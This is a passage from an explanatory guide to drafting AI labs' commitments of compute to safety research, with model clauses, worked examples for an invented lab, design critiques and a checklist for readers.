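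> Clause 8, amendment. A change that could reduce safety's compute or make the figures harder to check needs the trustees' approval and 90 days' public notice. The Lab first publishes how the change would have affected the last four quarters. Changes apply only to later quarters, and the Lab keeps every earlier version online. These rules also cover changes to this clause. The commitment runs for five years and then continues until the Lab replaces it under the same rules.

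Management can no longer weaken the promise alone or wait for it to expire, but a drafting mistake may have to stay in force for three months. Keeping old versions takes almost no effort. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) already keeps them for voluntary safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. For example, it preserves a goal on automated tests of safeguards, with its original deadline and the dates Anthropic set it (19 February 2026) and removed it from the roadmap (19 October).

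> **Clause 9, shortfall.** The Lab may make up a quarter's shortfall over the next two quarters. Any shortfall left at the end of a year is measured in percentage points or in units, whichever comes to more compute, and carries over with a 25% surcharge. If the Lab is still short a year later, it pays an independent research fund the cost of the missing compute and still owes the compute. The executive who approves the compute budget certifies the figures each quarter. In an emergency that outsiders can confirm, the trustees may halve the amount owed for one quarter, at most twice in two years, and the Lab makes up the other half later without the surcharge.

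Marlow gains nothing by delaying, and it can't pay to get out of the promise. The tradeoff is that it can still owe a debt after the managers who ran it up have left.

### Three wordings on the same history

Suppose Marlow's research compute triples in the second year and quadruples in the third, when Marlow buys another firm. The acquired firm's research accounts for 300 of that year's 1,200 units. Research compute triples again in the fourth year, then falls by a third in the fifth. The table shows what safety would receive under three wordings, using yearly totals for simplicity.

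| Year (all figures invented) | Research compute | Fixed 10 units | 10 percent share | 10 percent share with ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| 2 | 300 | 10 (3.3%) | 30 (10%) | 30 (10%) |
| 3 | 1,200 | 10 (0.8%) | 120 (10%) | 120 (10%) |
| 4 | 3,600 | 10 (0.3%) | 360 (10%) | 360 (10%) |
| 5 | 2,400 | 10 (0.4%) | 240 (10%) | 360 (15%) |
| All five | 7,600 | 50 (0.7%) | 760 (10%) | 880 (11.6%) |

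Marlow could keep the fixed promise and still give safety less than 1 percent of its research compute over the five years. The percentage rises by about half in the last year, although safety has the same number of chips as before, so a lab could report an improvement it did nothing to bring about.

The two share wordings differ only in the fifth year, when the plain share lets Marlow cut safety from 360 units to 240, while the ratchet holds it at 360, or 15 percent of the total. This is less of a burden than it may sound, because the ratchet cuts all other research by 37 percent, from 3,240 units to 2,040, and the plain share would already cut it by 33 percent.

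Clause 5 prevents Marlow from arguing that its promise covers only its original business and not the one it acquired. If the wording were vague about whose compute counts, Marlow could use that argument to owe 90 units in the third year instead of 120. If the acquired research then tripled along with everything else, the gap would grow from 30 units to 90 in the fourth year.

The contraction is also why clause 9 measures debts in both percentage points and units. Percentage points are the stricter measure only while a lab grows. Suppose Marlow falls 1 percentage point short in the fourth year, which is 36 units. The surcharge raises the debt to 1.25 percentage points, but in the fifth year those are worth only 30 units, so Marlow would repay less than it withheld. Measured in units, the debt with the surcharge is 45.

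#### Marlow starts to count its monitoring

In the fourth year, Marlow also starts counting the monitoring of its own AI agents as safety work. The monitoring uses 5 percent of research compute, or 180 units. This is realistic, because at the 20 percent overhead that Constantin reported for OpenAI's monitoring, 180 units would be enough to monitor 900 units of work, a quarter of Marlow's research compute.

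The next table assumes that monitoring stays at 5 percent in the fifth year.

| Wording (all figures invented) | Safety research in year 4 | Safety research in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share, monitoring counts | 180 (5%) | 120 (5%) |
| Share with ratchet, monitoring counts | 180 (5%) | 240 (10%) |
| Share, frozen definition | 360 (10%) | 240 (10%) |
| Share with ratchet, frozen definition | 360 (10%) | 360 (15%) |

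Under the plain share, Marlow still reports 360 units of safety work in the fourth year, but only 180 of them are research. The ratchet doesn't help that year, because it protects the reported amount no matter what Marlow counts toward it. Only the frozen definition keeps the full 360 units for research.

Over the five years, safety research gets 460 units under the plain share with monitoring and 880 under the full model text. More of that difference comes from the definition than from the ratchet, so a drafter who can get only one should insist on the definition.

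### Where the model text is too rigid

The ratchet causes the most trouble when a contraction is permanent. If Marlow's research compute stays at 2,400 units, it owes safety 360 units, or 15 percent, for the rest of the term, although it promised 10 percent. The cap would not reduce this obligation, because research compute would have to fall below 900 units before 360 exceeded 40 percent of it.

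One-off peaks cause a similar problem. Suppose 1,200 of the 3,600 units in the fourth year went to a single huge training run that Marlow never repeats. That run permanently adds 120 units to the compute Marlow must give to safety, and a lab that expects this might rent less compute for the run or try to classify it as customer service. The extra 120 units are partly justified because the run produces a stronger model that safety researchers need to study, though that need probably doesn't last forever.

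Locking in the average of the best two years, to smooth out the peak, removes nearly all the protection at a lab that grows as fast as Marlow. Its best two years are 120 and 360 units, which average 240, the same amount the plain share already requires in the fifth year.

A floor that falls slowly by a fixed rule would be better. Marlow would owe the full 360 units in the first year of a contraction, and each later year the floor would move halfway towards the ordinary share. If research compute stayed at 2,400, safety would get 300 units in the sixth year (12.5 percent) and 270 in the seventh. Safety researchers could finish large experiments, and Marlow would know its obligations without having to argue that the danger had passed.

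The commitment needs a separate rule for sales. If Marlow's research compute fell because it sold a division that used 1,200 units, the buyer would take over that research, but Marlow would still have to meet the whole floor. The floor should drop only by the amount of compute that the buyer commits to safety in writing. If the buyer committed 120 units, Marlow's floor would fall to 240.

Temporary pauses are less of a problem for Marlow's floor because it depends on all of Marlow's research compute over a whole year. When OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments in August 2026, the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2 percent in a week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Allocation to other classes rose by 17.2 percent. That week would have disrupted a floor tied to one model or project.

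Five years is also a long time to freeze a definition in this field. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) names adapting to new technology as one of the main challenges for any standard of this kind. To cover a new category such as monitoring, Marlow could raise the promised share to match, but a separate promise is safer, and clause 4 already allows one. Raising the share to 15 percent would promise 540 units in the fourth year and leave 360 of them for research. If monitoring later grew to 8 percent, only 7 percent would be left for research.

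A more basic objection is that a fixed share does not depend on how dangerous the lab's models are. The AI Futures Project thinks the ideal rule would limit the risk itself, as judged by outside assessors, for example to a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per month. The lab could then choose whichever way of becoming safer takes the fewest resources. However, the AI Futures Project admits that the judgments would be subjective, that labs would pressure the assessors, and that a risk limit might do little for long-term safety research. Long-term research is the work that Marlow's commitment protects best, so a lab could reasonably adopt both.

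### A lighter version for a small lab

Consider a second invented lab, with 40 employees, that rents all its chips from one cloud provider and spends $20 million a year on research compute. A 10 percent share is worth $2 million. A full audit at $500,000 would cost a quarter as much as the compute it was checking, and the lab may have no trustees. Losing one contract could halve its compute, and a ratchet would then take chips it needs to survive. It could adopt this instead:

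> In each half-year, the Lab gives safety research at least 10 percent of the compute it rents and does not use to serve customers. It may donate any part of this to outside safety researchers. It publishes the results and code of this work within six months, except for details that an outside reviewer agrees to withhold. Within 45 days after each half-year ends, it publishes the share, with a letter from its accountant, who checks the total against the cloud bills. If the share falls short, the Lab adds the missing percentage points to the next half-year's minimum. It announces any weaker terms 90 days before they take effect and keeps the old text online. Once it spends more than $200 million a year on research compute, it adopts the full commitment.

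This version replaces most of the audit with a requirement to publish, an idea from the AI Futures Project. A lab that must publish the results has little reason to use its safety compute to improve its models, because it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. This means nobody has to classify every project.

Requiring safety research to be published doesn't fully prevent it from advancing capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that a lab giving 25 percent of its compute to published safety research would still advance capabilities as much as if it had spent an extra 5 percent on capabilities work. Researchers may also avoid using the lab's best code in their experiments because publishing the work would leak it, which makes the results less relevant to the lab's real models. This second problem matters less for a small lab that builds on models anyone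 can download.

The option to donate compute is useful because a tenth of a small lab's chips may be too few for a serious experiment. Several labs could give their shares to the same university group, which could run one large study.

The last sentence of the lighter text is the one to defend in negotiations. A lab whose spending quadruples each year would go from $20 million to $200 million in about 20 months. Without that sentence, it could still be using the small-lab version when it spends billions.

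### A checklist for judging a published commitment

A reader can try any published wording on Marlow's five years, even without knowing anything about the real lab's compute. If the wording doesn't give an amount for each year, it is too vague to enforce. These questions cover the rest:

1. What exactly has the lab promised a share of, and does that total include rented chips, acquired firms and research that others run for it?
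2. If the lab triples in size, does the amount for safety triple too?
3. If research shrinks, how much can the lab take away from safety in the first year?
4. What share did safety get before the promise? If the lab won't say, the promise may require no change.
5. How much must the lab deliver in the first year? A total for several years can leave nearly everything to the end.
6. Which counted activities would the lab carry out anyway, because customers, regulators or its own security require them?
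7. Can the lab add new kinds of work to the safety figure before the term ends?
8. Does the lab have to announce a missed target, or can it just stop mentioning it?
9. Can someone outside the lab see the logs, the cloud bills and the refused requests, and publish a bad result without permission?
10. Who besides management must agree before the lab weakens the promise, and how much warning does the public get?
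11. If the lab falls one percentage point short, does it lose more than it gains from using those chips for something else?
12. Do the lab's blog post, legal filings and executives' interviews all describe the same promise? If they differ, judge the lab by the weakest version that it could later defend.
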